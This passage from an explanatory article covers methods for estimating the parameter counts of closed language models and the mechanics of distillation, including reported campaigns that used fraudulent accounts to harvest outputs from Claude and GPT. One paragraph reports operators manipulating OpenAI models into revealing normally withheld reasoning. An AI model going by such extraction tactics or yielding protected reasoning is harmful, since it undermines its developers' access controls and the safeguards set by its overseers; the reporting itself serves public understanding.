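The first version of the study estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers who post as Sturb and LawrenceC checked this estimate in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026). The original scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero. Small models guess more often, so this raised their scores most and distorted the calibration line. The researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about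 1.5 trillion, which they did not consider reliable either.

In reply, Li recalculated the size of GPT-5.5 with different scoring rules and sets of open models. The results ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and reports ranges. Its estimates still depend on the scoring rule, because penalties that fit the open models almost equally well can change the estimates for closed models by a factor of two or three.

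*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from its recall of famous texts instead of obscure facts. The observer gives the model between 4 and 24 consecutive words from a work such as *Hamlet* or the US Constitution and asks for the next word. Almost every large model was trained on these texts, so differences in recall should depend mainly on size. The test covers 37 texts and takes 123,000 short prompts per model, or a few million tokens. Ellis and colleagues needed more than 200 billion tokens for NightVision.

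Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, all of which use every parameter for each token. When Nikolić held out one model at a time, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a lower bound, which is the larger of two numbers:

- half the size that the calibration curve predicts
- the size of the largest calibration model that the hidden model clearly beats across the 37 texts

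Nikolić's lower bound on parameter count was correct for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, but it ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size. Among closed models, the lower bound was 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-4.1. Bojie Li estimates that GPT-4.1 has 2.2 trillion parameters. Both results could be correct, but Li's estimate is about 20 times the lower bound.

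The observer must also be able to turn reasoning off, because a model that reasons first may do better than its size would suggest. This requirement rules out GPT-6 Astra, for example.

### Copying a model by training on its text

In distillation, developers adjust the weights of one model, the student, so that it assigns higher probability to tokens generated by another, the teacher. Suppose that after some prompt the teacher writes A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. The student's average log probability for these tokens is 0.7·ln q(A) + 0.3·ln q(B), where q is the student's distribution. This average is highest when q(A) = 0.7 and q(B) = 0.3, so training on enough sampled text moves the student toward probabilities that the API never returns.

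The student doesn't need thousands of draws for every prompt. It uses the same weights for all prompts, so what it learns from one answer also affects its answers to similar prompts. It can still be wrong about rare tokens and about prompts unlike those in its training data.

The training compares only outputs, so nothing in this procedure pulls the student's weights toward the teacher's. The two models can have different architectures and sizes. A student with 10 billion parameters can't have the same weights as a teacher with a trillion, but it may give the same answers to most questions in some field. Even if the two had the same architecture and gave identical outputs, their weights could still differ because of symmetries.

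Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the disputes concern copying by competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said this violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

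The reported scale grew later in the year. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Hacker News, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies described this extraction as the core of the companies' development strategy, but acknowledged that distillation is also a legitimate research technique.

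These quantities are too small to determine a large model's weights without strong assumptions about the weights' structure. If each of the 16 million exchanges returned 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a sixtieth of the minimum needed to determine a trillion arbitrary 16-bit weights. At the same length, 151 million exchanges would provide about a sixth of that minimum. A company doesn't need a competitor's original weights to obtain its capabilities.

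Some of the campaigns also targeted hidden reasoning. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) that operators had manipulated its models into reproducing reasoning that the API normally withholds. They did this through ordinary interactions, without breaking encryption or entering a database. Joshi and colleagues proved that learning from whole chains can be far easier than learning from final answers alone, which helps explain why the reasoning is valuable to a competitor.

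### How close the copies come

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how closely a student model matches its teacher. Nie and colleagues trained a student on written solutions, and it acquired nearly all of its teacher's gain in mathematics. But that student began as an earlier copy of the teacher and had to learn only one skill, whereas a competitor usually starts from a different model and wants many skills.

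Bojie Li compared models by taking obscure questions that two models both answered wrongly and measuring how often they gave the same wrong answer. The share was close to zero for most pairs of models from different companies, but 56 percent for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared between 36 and 50 percent of its wrong answers with each of four models from other companies, including GPT-4o, which Li considers consistent with training on text from several models. Between models from one company, shares this high usually indicate common weights, so the test can't reliably distinguish common weights from heavy training on another model's text.

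Size probably limits which abilities a student can acquire. Among open models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two percentage points a month, while accuracy on Li's obscure facts did not clearly change over time. If the calibration line also holds for distilled models, a student a tenth the size of its teacher would score about 16 points lower on those facts, however much of the teacher's text it learned from.
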